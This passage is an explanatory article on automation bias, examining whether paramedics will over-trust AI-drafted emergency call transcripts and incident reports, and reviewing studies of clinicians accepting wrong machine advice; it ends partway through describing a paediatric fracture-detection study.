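# Automation bias in emergency clinical decision support, and whether paramedics will over-trust machine-generated transcripts and incident reports

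## The question, and the records paramedics are asked to check

Automation bias occurs when people rely on machine output instead of their own checks, and so make more errors when the output is wrong than they would have made without it. In medicine, researchers have studied it mostly in clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, diagnoses, risk scores or treatment advice. Ambulance services are now adopting a different kind of software, which transcribes speech and drafts the report a crew must file after each call. The paramedic reads the draft, corrects it and signs it.

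Will paramedics over-trust these drafts, relying on them more than is justified by the drafts' accuracy and the paramedics' own means of checking? Shannon Gollnick, a flight paramedic and consultant, sees a real danger of this and attributes it to automation bias. Once a tool is mostly right, Gollnick wrote in EMS1's *Charting the future*, crews may begin to "overlook errors, rubber-stamp suggestions or even defend faulty documentation". The prediction is plausible, but it applies findings about advice to the checking of documents, which is a different task.

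### One call and its records

In *A Legal Perspective on the Use of AI*, the ambulance-service lawyer Stark (2026) presents a teaching case in which a 72-year-old man has fallen about eight feet from a ladder and complains of pain in his right hip. Suppose he lives in Seattle and his wife dials 911.

Software from the Danish company Corti listens to her call, as it does to every 911 medical call in the city. Since December 2023, it has sent the dispatcher a message whenever it classes a caller as suitable for a nurse telephone line, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). These messages are decision support, and dispatchers may ignore them without penalty. Speech software can also transcribe what callers say. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of 25 American emergency clinicians, includes such transcription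 among the kinds of AI most relevant to ambulance work. A machine may therefore have written the call transcript, one record of the case, before any paramedic meets the patient.

The dispatcher sends an ambulance. At the house a crew member tells the man that software will transcribe their conversation, then opens the Corti Assistant app on a city phone. Seattle began a pilot of the app in August 2026 that will run for at least six months, and Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) describes the procedure. The crew still takes notes by hand, and the department treats those notes as the source of truth. A crew member reads and corrects the app's transcript. A language model then picks out items that emergency practitioners chose in advance, such as blood pressure, chief complaint and medicines, and places them in a template with links back to the transcript. The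 crew member checks the result and pastes it into ESO, a records system that the fire department shares with its ambulance contractor and the receiving hospitals. The record locks once the crew has finished its part. Later readers can add corrections but generally cannot delete what is already there.

The department counts two human checks in this procedure. The same person may well perform both, and by the second check that person has already approved the text the template comes from. The department has also excluded recording from the pilot, which suggests that a crew member who doubts a line of the transcript can check it against the handwritten notes but not against an audio recording.

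Crews elsewhere would produce the man's report differently. In Maryland, a medic can read the patient's vital signs aloud into a short voice clip, and the statewide report system suggests entries for the medic to accept, according to *AI Assist Functionality Available* (2025), a bulletin from the state's emergency medical institute, MIEMSS. *American Ambulance Streamlines EMS Documentation Workflows with AI*, a case study by the vendor ImageTrend, describes how crews at a large California service dictate the whole narrative and photograph paperwork to fill in other fields. ESO offers an optional feature that needs no speech. The crew completes the structured fields of the chart, clicks once, and receives a written narrative to review and approve, according to EMS1's *AI-powered narratives return hours to understaffed crews*, an article that ESO sponsored.

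In London, a paramedic in the control room might assess a less badly hurt caller by telephone. The London Ambulance Service (2025) announced after its first trial that an AI scribe, a system that records and transcribes an encounter and drafts the clinical note, can turn these calls into structured notes.

A crew that attends in person usually produces a patient care report. Under the San Francisco Emergency Medical Services Agency's *Documentation of Prehospital Care* (2026), this is a legal document that covers a patient's care from dispatch to handover. Its fields hold the times of the call, dispatch and arrival; repeated vital signs; the physical assessment; and each treatment and the patient's response. It also has a narrative, the written account that makes up most of what people mean by an incident report. If the crew cannot obtain a required item, they must explain why in the narrative.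 The agency expects the report by the end of the shift or within 24 hours, whichever comes first, and the hospital gets a copy.

### From sound or data to a report

Automatic speech recognition software turns recorded speech into text. It first cuts the sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures how much energy each slice holds at each pitch. A neural network trained on many hours of transcribed speech then estimates which words most likely produced that pattern, taking the neighbouring words into account, and the program outputs the most likely sequence it finds. A siren, or two people talking at once, makes errors more likely, but wrong words usually look the same as correct ones in the transcript.

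A large language model then receives the transcript with instructions, such as a template for an ambulance report. It writes its output a word or a fragment of a word at a time, each time choosing a likely continuation of everything before it. It can turn ten minutes of interrupted talk into four tidy sentences, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that each sentence has a counterpart in the transcript. A draft can contain invented content, which is text with no basis in what anyone said or did, and it can leave out facts from the conversation. The Seattle Fire Department accepts that the transcription and the model can each introduce errors. Its links from template to transcript should help a crew member find invented content, but they will not help with a word that the recogniser transcribed wrongly, because the template will match the transcript.

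A narrative generated from structured fields has a different kind of error, because the model has access only to the chart, not to the call. Errors, inconsistencies and gaps in the chart carry over into the narrative, as the billing company Digitech warns its customers. If a medic picks the wrong drug from a menu, the narrative will repeat the mistake, and a reviewer who compares it with the chart will find no discrepancy.

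When software works from recorded speech, errors can enter earlier. It may transcribe a dose incorrectly or attribute a bystander's remark to the patient. The transcript also omits anything the crew did without speaking, such as feeling for a pulse below the injured hip. Dictation after the call avoids some of these problems because the medic decides what to include, but the account then depends on the medic's memory, and the speech recogniser can still introduce errors.

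Stark's sample draft about the man with the hip injury mentions his fall, hip pain and stable vital signs, but not that he denied losing consciousness, striking his head, taking blood thinners or feeling dizzy beforehand. Clinicians call such statements pertinent negatives, and these bear on whether to protect his spine and scan his head. Nothing in the draft is false, so a reader may have little reason to suspect that anything is missing. A narrative generated from fields would lack the denials if the crew had never entered them, while one generated from speech could lack them even if he had said them all aloud.

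### The people who read it

San Francisco assigns the report to the person who mainly directed the patient's care, so the first reviewer is normally a paramedic who was there but was busy at the time. Zhang, Joy and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics and Challenges of Clinical Documentation in Self-Organized Fast-Paced Medical Work*, stress that ambulance teams have no designated role for documentation. Seattle does name one lead per call to do the charting, but on a crew of two the lead probably has other tasks as well. A crewmate may also read the draft, but a crewmate who drove can confirm what happened at the house and not what the patient said on the way to hospital.

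The service's quality reviewer was never at the scene and works from the record. Software is starting to do this job too. Stark describes programs that review and score charts and pass the low-scoring ones to a person. HTN, a health technology news site, reported that South East Coast Ambulance Service in England was planning to automate its clinical audit during the 2026/27 financial year. A fluent narrative with a wrong dose might score well, and then no human reviewer would open it.

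Hospital clinicians read the report to treat the patient. They can compare it with the crew's spoken handover and, if the patient can talk, with his own account. The Seattle Fire Department counts on them as a further safeguard because a medical professional can later amend the patient's record. But a doctor will amend a statement only if something contradicts it. A false entry such as "denies use of blood thinners" may remain until someone checks the patient's medication list.

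State officials and local agencies place the main responsibility for accuracy on the crew. NASEMSO's *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), guidance from the association of American state ambulance officials, calls for human review of every field that generative AI has filled and holds the clinician fully accountable for accuracy. The San Francisco Emergency Medical Services Agency, in a revision dated August 2026, holds crews responsible for the outcome of any AI-generated error. Under that revision, crews "shall" disclose that they used AI but "should" review and verify what it wrote. Varone (2026), in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers*, raises the legal concern that nobody may be able to tell whether a passage records the responder's own recollection or an algorithm's reconstruction of events. These arrangements depend on paramedics checking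 the draft and being able to spot its errors.

### Adoption in late 2026

AI use is growing from a low base. In the annual What Paramedics Want survey, the share of respondents reporting AI tools "for clinical care or documentation" rose from 6% in 2025 to 22% in 2026, according to EMS1's *EMS staffing shortages demand technology that frees crews for 911 calls*. The share of crews who review generated narratives could be much smaller, because the survey counts people rather than services and groups report-writing with clinical tools. But the survey asks about technology that the respondent's agency uses, so it may miss private use. HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence in ePCR Writing* (2025) points out that crew members can paste their notes into ChatGPT or another outside chatbot, and Stark warns managers that unapproved "shadow AI" is already in use in the field and the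 station.

In December 2025 NASEMSO described adoption as early-stage, and in June 2026 Hou and colleagues still called the integration of AI into ambulance work limited. The tools are available more widely than they are used. Maryland made its tool available across the state on 18 December 2025, but left each agency to switch it on. London moved from its control-room trial to a one-year pilot across the clinical hub and ambulance operations, according to HTN's *AI pilot outcomes and future initiatives at London Ambulance Service NHS Trust* (2025). South East Coast tried the same company's scribe in its emergency operations centres, where clinicians were to check and approve the notes, as HTN's *South East Coast Ambulance Service launches pilot of ambient voice technology* reported. Staff were not required to use the scribe. Both English services started with telephone assessments, which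 are quieter than a roadside and leave the clinician's hands free, so their experience may not apply to crews in the field.

Ambulance services have reasons to want help with documentation. EMS1's *National EMS documentation report reveals gaps in training, time and tech* describes a 2025 American survey of clinicians, managers, billing staff and medical directors. Nearly 60% of leaders named documentation among their most significant challenges, and 45% of medical directors said that narratives frequently lack detail. Typed reports are therefore a weak standard for machine-generated ones to beat. A service could have better records on average while its paramedics still sign errors they should have caught.

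### The argument in five premises

The case for expecting over-trust draws on several bodies of research, and it is easier to test when its steps stand apart.

1. Clinicians accept wrong advice from machines.
2. Emergency conditions, such as time pressure and frequent interruption, make this worse.
3. Machine-generated transcripts and reports contain errors that the text does not reveal.
4. People who check a draft fail in the same way as people who judge advice.
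5. The reviewer often lacks the knowledge needed to catch the error.

Conclusion: paramedics will over-trust machine-generated transcripts and incident reports.

The research on wrong advice and on emergency conditions applies to paramedics' records only if the fourth premise holds, and that premise could be wrong in either direction, because checking a draft could be easier or harder than judging advice. It should be easier because a suggested diagnosis is usually one statement about something the clinician does not yet know, while a draft report makes dozens of statements about things the paramedic has just seen and done. A paramedic who gave aspirin ten minutes ago should easily notice if the draft lists morphine instead. But a paramedic can also read thirty correct statements and skim past an error in the thirty-first. If the draft omits a patient's denial of a symptom, there is no wrong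 text to notice. Paramedics also check the draft at the end of the job, perhaps with another call waiting.

Records could contain many errors even if every paramedic read every line carefully, because reviewers cannot correct an error that neither the text nor their own memory reveals. Such an error may harm the patient just as badly, but it is not in itself evidence of automation bias, and telling crews to read more carefully would not prevent it. An uncaught error shows over-trust only if the reviewer had the means to catch it and did not use them, or had no good reason to trust the passage and signed it anyway.

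## What automation bias is and how to tell it from reasonable trust

Automation bias covers only the extra errors that come from relying on a machine instead of checking. A wrong entry in a signed report does not by itself show automation bias, because paramedics also make mistakes when they write without help.

One experiment that Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, isolated such errors. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer and responded to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18.

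Looser definitions of automation bias are common. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita define it as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. This definition doesn't require comparing people's performance with and without the system, so a researcher could count errors that people would have made anyway as automation bias.

### Commission and omission errors

An omission error is a failure to act or notice because the machine gave no prompt, as when Skitka's students missed the unannounced events. A commission error is following machine output that is wrong. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of the six.

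Both errors can happen to the crew treating the man who fell from a ladder. Suppose he tells the paramedic that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner. If the software writes "denies use of blood thinners" and the paramedic signs the report, that is a commission error. If the draft doesn't mention blood thinners, and a paramedic who would have recorded the warfarin on a blank form fails to add it, that is an omission error. The omission error is the paramedic's failure to notice the missing fact, not the software's failure to include it.

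Skitka could not compare commission errors between the groups with and without an automated aid, because only the group with the aid could follow its wrong instructions. The comparison is easier with incident reports, because a tired paramedic typing from memory can also wrongly write that a patient denies taking blood thinners. Researchers can therefore count the same error in reports written with and without a machine-generated draft.

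### Complacency, anchoring and trust

Complacency means checking a usually reliable machine less often than its error rate warrants. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that it occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that it affects both experts and novices. Complacency can last for months without causing an error. For example, a paramedic who signs every draft unread is complacent even if every draft is right.

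How much checking is warranted? A simple rule is that a check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the entry is wrong, *d* the chance that the check would reveal this, *H* the harm the error would do and *c* the cost of checking. By this rule a paramedic can sensibly verify every drug dose and skim the street address.

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer a person sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate in view. One standard measure of the pull, which they explain, is the weight of advice:

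weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a paramedic estimates a patient's blood loss at 400 ml, software suggests 800 ml and the paramedic settles on 600 ml, the weight given to the advice is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues regard 0.5 as generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. They cite earlier research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards the advice. A large weight is therefore not a sign of error, and moving towards an accurate figure improves the estimate. A crewmate who calls out a number first may also cause anchoring. The measure suits numbers better than narratives, because a paramedic cannot move halfway towards a statement such as "denies use of blood thinners".

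Psychologists usually measure trust as an attitude that people report in a questionnaire, but people can act differently from how that attitude suggests. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already carried a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI grader had. When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were an estimated 22% further from the correct one under the AI label than under the colleague label. When it was too generous, the label made no reliable difference. Yet the teachers rated the AI grader less favourably than the human one. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant."

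By contrast, in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment on how people evaluate AI suggestions, sceptical participants caught errors more reliably, and attitude predicted performance better than anything else the researchers measured. There is little evidence on whether this holds in medicine. A scoping review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found eleven studies that recorded clinicians' attitudes beforehand, but none that tested whether those attitudes affected performance. A survey in which paramedics say they distrust their software is therefore weak evidence that they catch its mistakes.

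### Reliance that a tool has earned

A person who relies on an accurate tool will sometimes repeat its errors, but may still be right to rely on it. The aid in Skitka's study produced automation bias but also improved the students' overall performance. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events with the aid and 83.68 without it.

Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call one form of reliance on software "normative". They studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays. A reader who learns that unmarked areas seldom contain cancer may reasonably search them less closely, and will then miss an occasional cancer that the software also missed. Alberdi and colleagues object to calling this "complacency" because the word implies the reader is at fault for what may be a sound use of limited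 time.

Skitka also asked whether people prefer a computer to other sources when they can see both. Seventy students imagined that a flight computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other engine was failing. They knew how reliable each source was, generally followed the more reliable one, and on average did not favour the computer. Skitka inferred that the commission errors in the simulator came from failing to look at the gauges rather than from looking at them and discounting them.

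A workable test of reasonable trust is whether the aid is likely to be more accurate than the other information available. The students in the simulator had perfectly accurate gauges on the same screen as the aid, so the aid's record could not justify following it when the gauges disagreed. A paramedic's memory and handwritten notes are more fallible than those gauges. Relying on the draft is reasonable where it is likely to be more accurate than memory and notes, for instance on the exact time of a blood pressure reading that the monitor sent automatically, but much less reasonable on whether the paramedic gave aspirin.

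### Two measures and what they require

The most direct measure subtracts one error rate from another:

excess errors = error rate with wrong output − error rate with no output

Measuring automation bias requires known correct answers, cases in which the output is wrong, and a comparable group that handles the same cases without the output. *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, Goddard's 2012 doctoral thesis, includes a systematic review of 74 studies from medicine, aviation and other fields, also published with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Only four of the healthcare studies were similar enough to combine. In those four, participants given wrong computer output erred in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), while the comparison groups erred in 172 of 407 (42%). Goddard estimated from the pooled results that wrong output raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Without the comparison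 groups, a reader might have blamed the computer for every error in the 54%.

Goddard prefers another measure, the "negative consultation", in which someone starts with the right answer and abandons it after seeing wrong output. This excludes people who would have been wrong anyway. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, who tested AI agents and not people, express the rate as a conditional probability:

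reversal rate = P(final answer wrong | first answer right and output wrong)

Here researchers must record each participant's answer before showing the output. Ideally they also have a control group that answers twice without seeing the output, because some people change a correct answer on second thoughts. The studies Goddard found had no such control. The method is also awkward for reports because a paramedic would have to write an account before seeing the draft. That removes most of the reason for having a draft and may make the paramedic better at reviewing it.

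Published reversal rates can look reassuringly low because researchers divide by all cases, including those where the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong. In the four studies in Goddard's review, negative consultations, where a clinician switches from a right answer to a wrong one after advice, made up 6% to 11% of all cases. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 520 simulated cases, first alone and then with advice that was wrong 30% of the time. They switched from right to wrong in about 27 cases, or 5.2%. But their first answer was right only about half the time, so roughly 79 cases would have had both a right first answer and wrong advice. If all the reversals happened in those cases, the reversal rate among them was about 34%.

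### Harm from the draft and deference to the machine

The apparent size of automation bias depends on the comparison group. In an invented example, researchers pick 100 facts from recorded calls and plant an error about each one in machine-written drafts. Paramedics who review the drafts leave 60 of the errors uncorrected. A similar group, told that a colleague wrote the same drafts, leaves 50. A third group writes reports unaided and gets 20 of the 100 facts wrong.

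Starting from a wrong draft adds 40 errors (60 − 20). Deference to a machine accounts for 10 of them (60 − 50), because those two totals differ only in who reviewers thought wrote the draft. The other 30 occur even when reviewers believe a colleague wrote it. A course that taught paramedics to treat AI as no more authoritative than a colleague could therefore prevent at most 10 errors, whereas having them note the key facts before opening the draft might help prevent any of the 40.

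Each of the 40 counts as automation bias only if the reviewer let the draft replace their own checking. Some reviewers may have checked diligently and overlooked a wrong digit, so the researchers would also need to record whether reviewers consulted their notes or went back to the transcript.

The 40 errors also concern only facts that the draft gets wrong. Suppose ordinary drafts get 5 facts in every 100 wrong, and reviewers still miss 60% of those errors but never introduce errors of their own. The reviewed reports would contain 3 errors per 100 facts, compared with 20 if unaided paramedics get 20% of all facts wrong. With these invented figures, reports based on drafts would contain more errors only if the drafts got more than a third of the facts wrong, because 60% of one third is 20%. A service whose paramedics show strong automation bias could still be right to buy the software, provided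 that the errors the software introduces are no more dangerous than those it prevents.

The comparison between machine and colleague is valid only if the two sets of drafts are identical. In an experiment by Roy and colleagues, agents abandoned correct answers more often when a false finding came from a supposed radiologist than from a software tool. But the radiologist's finding was written as a sentence and the tool's as structured data, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the source from that of the format.

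### What the word "automation" adds

*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) avoided that problem. The researchers showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, and two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but half the doctors were told it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

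Radiologists performed about 40% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The supposed source of the advice did not significantly affect either group's accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but they were no better at resisting it. 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors gave a wrong diagnosis in both of the cases where they received wrong advice.

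Gaube and colleagues measured the equivalents of the 60 and the 50 in the invented example and found them about equal. They had no group without advice, so they had no equivalent of the 20. Doctors did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, but the study can't show how much worse they did than they would have done alone.

Later results are mixed and do not show that people consistently defer more to machines than to humans. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials, physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from AI. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three Dutch studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, in which participants used numerical predictions about schoolteachers. Participants did not follow an algorithm more than a human expert in any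 of the three studies, and civil servants followed it less. The Greek teachers deferred more to the machine, but only when its mark was harsh.

"Automation" therefore identifies where the wrong output came from, but may not explain why people accept it. Automation could still matter because of when and how often software gives its output. Gaube and colleagues point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves, while software can offer a diagnosis before they have formed a view. Report software can likewise give a paramedic a finished draft on every call, which few colleagues would do. As a result, paramedics could sign many more wrong entries even if they trusted the software no more than they would trust a crewmate.

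### An error that nothing could expose

For example, a service's quality reviewer who was not on the call might read a draft in which a patient's chest pain began one hour before the ambulance arrived. The patient had said four hours. Nobody kept a recording, there is no time in the crew's notes, the crew have forgotten, and the patient has died. One hour is consistent with everything else in the chart, and the reviewer approves the draft.

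The reviewer accepted wrong machine output, but this is not automation bias. Skitka's definition of a commission error requires that the person failed to use or overrode other available information. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, similarly describes automation bias as accepting recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. The reviewer had no such information and would have passed the same line if a paramedic had typed it. This is not complacency either, because the chance that a check would reveal the error (*d* in the rule above) was zero.

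It can still be over-trust, depending on how much confidence the reviewer places in the entry. If the reviewer knows that the software often gets times wrong, yet certifies the time as accurate and uses it to judge whether the crew chose the right hospital, that is more reliance than either the software's accuracy or the reviewer's means of checking can justify. Alberdi and colleagues found evidence of something similar with hard-to-detect cancers, where readers relied on the software because they had nothing better, even if they did not trust it. Kahn and colleagues' looser definition would class the reviewer's conduct as automation bias. If the reviewer instead marked the time as unconfirmed, the error would stay in the record, but the reviewer would no longer be over-trusting the entry.

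## How often clinicians accept wrong machine advice

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The machine that records it can also print a diagnosis for a doctor to check, so hospitals had evidence of how doctors respond to wrong machine advice well before language models.

*Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bogun, Anh and colleagues, 2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs from 1,085 patients in which software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The software was wrong about 382 of the patients. For 92 of these patients (24%), the doctor who ordered the ECG failed to correct the reading. Thirty-nine patients started inappropriate treatment, including blood thinners and drugs to control heart rhythm. The faulty reading led to a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation in 43 patients.

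*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* reports that software used in Swedish primary care wrongly diagnosed one of these two related heart rhythms in 89 of 988 patients. Doctors left 36 of the 89 errors (40%) uncorrected, and 12 patients received inappropriate blood thinners. The Swedish doctors caught a smaller share of the errors than the doctors in the earlier study, but only 3.6% of their patients were left with an uncorrected error, compared with 8.5%, because the software was wrong less often.

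Neither team had doctors read the same traces without the printed diagnosis. Some doctors would have misread them anyway, so 24% and 40% are upper limits on the share of wrong readings that doctors accepted because of the software.

*The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009) compared residents who saw a wrong computer reading with residents who did not. At teaching conferences, 105 hospital residents in internal and emergency medicine heard a case described, then took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, but some also carried a computer reading that wrongly reported acute ischaemia, meaning that part of the heart was short of blood. The reading made no significant difference to how the residents interpreted the ECG, but 30% of those who saw it recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared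 with 10% of those who did not.

The difference also appeared among residents who had themselves concluded that the trace showed ischaemia. In that group, 54% recommended the procedure with a matching computer reading and 25% without one. The printed reading may have made them confident enough to act on a mistake they had already made. A study that recorded only their interpretations would have found no effect. The result comes from a single ECG, and another trace might have produced a larger or smaller difference.

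### Prescribing with faulty alerts

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested the decision-support alerts that appear when a doctor orders a risky drug. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student worked through nine fictional cases with a list of medicines to prescribe, and every list included one medicine that was unsafe for that patient. A pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious.

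In three cases the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three it correctly flagged the unsafe medicine. In the last three it missed the unsafe medicine and flagged a safe one instead, so the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them.

Without alerts, students missed the unsafe medicine in 49% of cases. They missed it in 8% of cases with correct alerts and in 78% with faulty ones. They left out the safe medicine in 64% of cases where the software wrongly flagged it, compared with 7% of cases without alerts. In the terms of the previous section, faulty alerts produced 29 extra omission errors and 57 extra commission errors per 100 cases.

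The students could have caught these faults by checking the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert. The researchers had told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, that they should always check the reference, and that they should follow it if the two disagreed. Some may never have opened it. Others may have opened it and still followed the alert. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people looked at all the information they needed to reject faulty automation and followed it anyway.

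### Specialists and the effect of experience

Students might be unusually easy to mislead. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly produced by AI. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

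| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These are some of the largest effects in the literature, but they come from comparing wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, about 25 percentage points of the 37-point gap would be harm from wrong suggestions, and the rest would be benefit from right ones. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* has the same limitation. Its clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not.

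In a small study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI markings. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 in both conditions. With so few readings, the study could have missed a modest effect on the very experienced group.

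Experience therefore seems to help, but how much may depend on the kind of advice being checked. If software marks an aneurysm on a scan, an expert can look at that spot and reject the mark. A rating of how suspicious a whole mammogram looks is more a matter of degree, so even an expert may find it hard to rule out a slightly wrong rating.

The same pattern appeared in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents in which more advanced training markedly protected residents against wrong advice. For junior physicians, according to *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, "a correct alert helps most, but an incorrect one can harm most".

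Even clinicians in the same specialty differ widely in how they respond to wrong advice. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, doctors received wrong advice twice. Many gave a wrong diagnosis both times, but 28% of the radiologists and 17% of the other doctors rejected the advice both times. An average acceptance rate may therefore describe few of the doctors in the study.

### Advice from language models

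*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

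Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the whole adjusted loss came from the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. Participants could also choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and only about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

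The trial shows that physicians can still be misled by wrong advice after a course in AI. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped. There was also no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may again be due to the benefit of good advice. A later trial with 72 AI-trained physicians tested a behavioural nudge as a remedy.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the AI suggested a wrong diagnosis in 51 of the 140 consultations where physicians could see its suggestions. The physicians gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51, or 57%. Comparison with an unaided group considerably changes the interpretation of that figure, which on its own suggests that physicians usually follow bad advice.

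But the researchers also ran the AI in the background of 120 consultations without showing its suggestions to the physicians. The AI was wrong in 47 of these, and the physicians made the same mistake on their own in 19 of those 47 (40%). The remaining difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant.

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, although on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this result with a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgment when classifying images. The dermatologists were working within their specialty, which may explain some of the difference.

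### Emergency decisions

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came closer to emergency conditions with an online experiment based on real cases of injured children. The 35 participants were surgeons, emergency physicians and other hospital clinicians trained in trauma care. In each of 12 cases, they heard a report from the ambulance crew and then the hospital examination findings, which together lasted about a minute and a half. They had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment.

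Three cases came with no AI support and three with a display that summarised the patient's information. The other six had the same display, plus recommendations on transfusion and brain surgery that appeared after the recording ended. Three of the 12 recommendations each participant could receive were wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with AI information and recommendations as with no AI. Mastrianni and colleagues found no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with wrong ones, which is the opposite of the mammography result.

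This is partly because participants had often made up their minds before the advice appeared. In 31 decisions, a participant had already chosen the right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two of these decisions (about 6%) changed to the wrong answer. Right recommendations also had limited influence. Participants who had first chosen a wrong answer and then saw a right recommendation corrected themselves 15 times and kept the wrong answer 51 times. Twelve participants ignored the recommendations altogether.

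It is less clear that the recommendations caused the improvement. Among answers that participants settled on before the recording ended, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with only the summary, although the displays were the same up to that point. Chance may explain some of this gap. Participants may also have widened it by correcting some wrong early answers after seeing the recommendations, which removed those answers from the early group.

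The experiment therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that emergency clinicians who have already formed a view can be hard to mislead. It provides less evidence about people who see the machine's answer first. Only 12 decisions in the whole experiment were first answers given after a wrong recommendation had appeared, and half of those were wrong.

The German study *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (Ziegner, Pape and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial software that made its own mistakes, rather than mistakes planted by researchers. Three residents read 1,672 sets of X-rays from a children's emergency department. They diagnosed each set on their own, then reconsidered their diagnosis with the help of the software, which was right 87% of the time.

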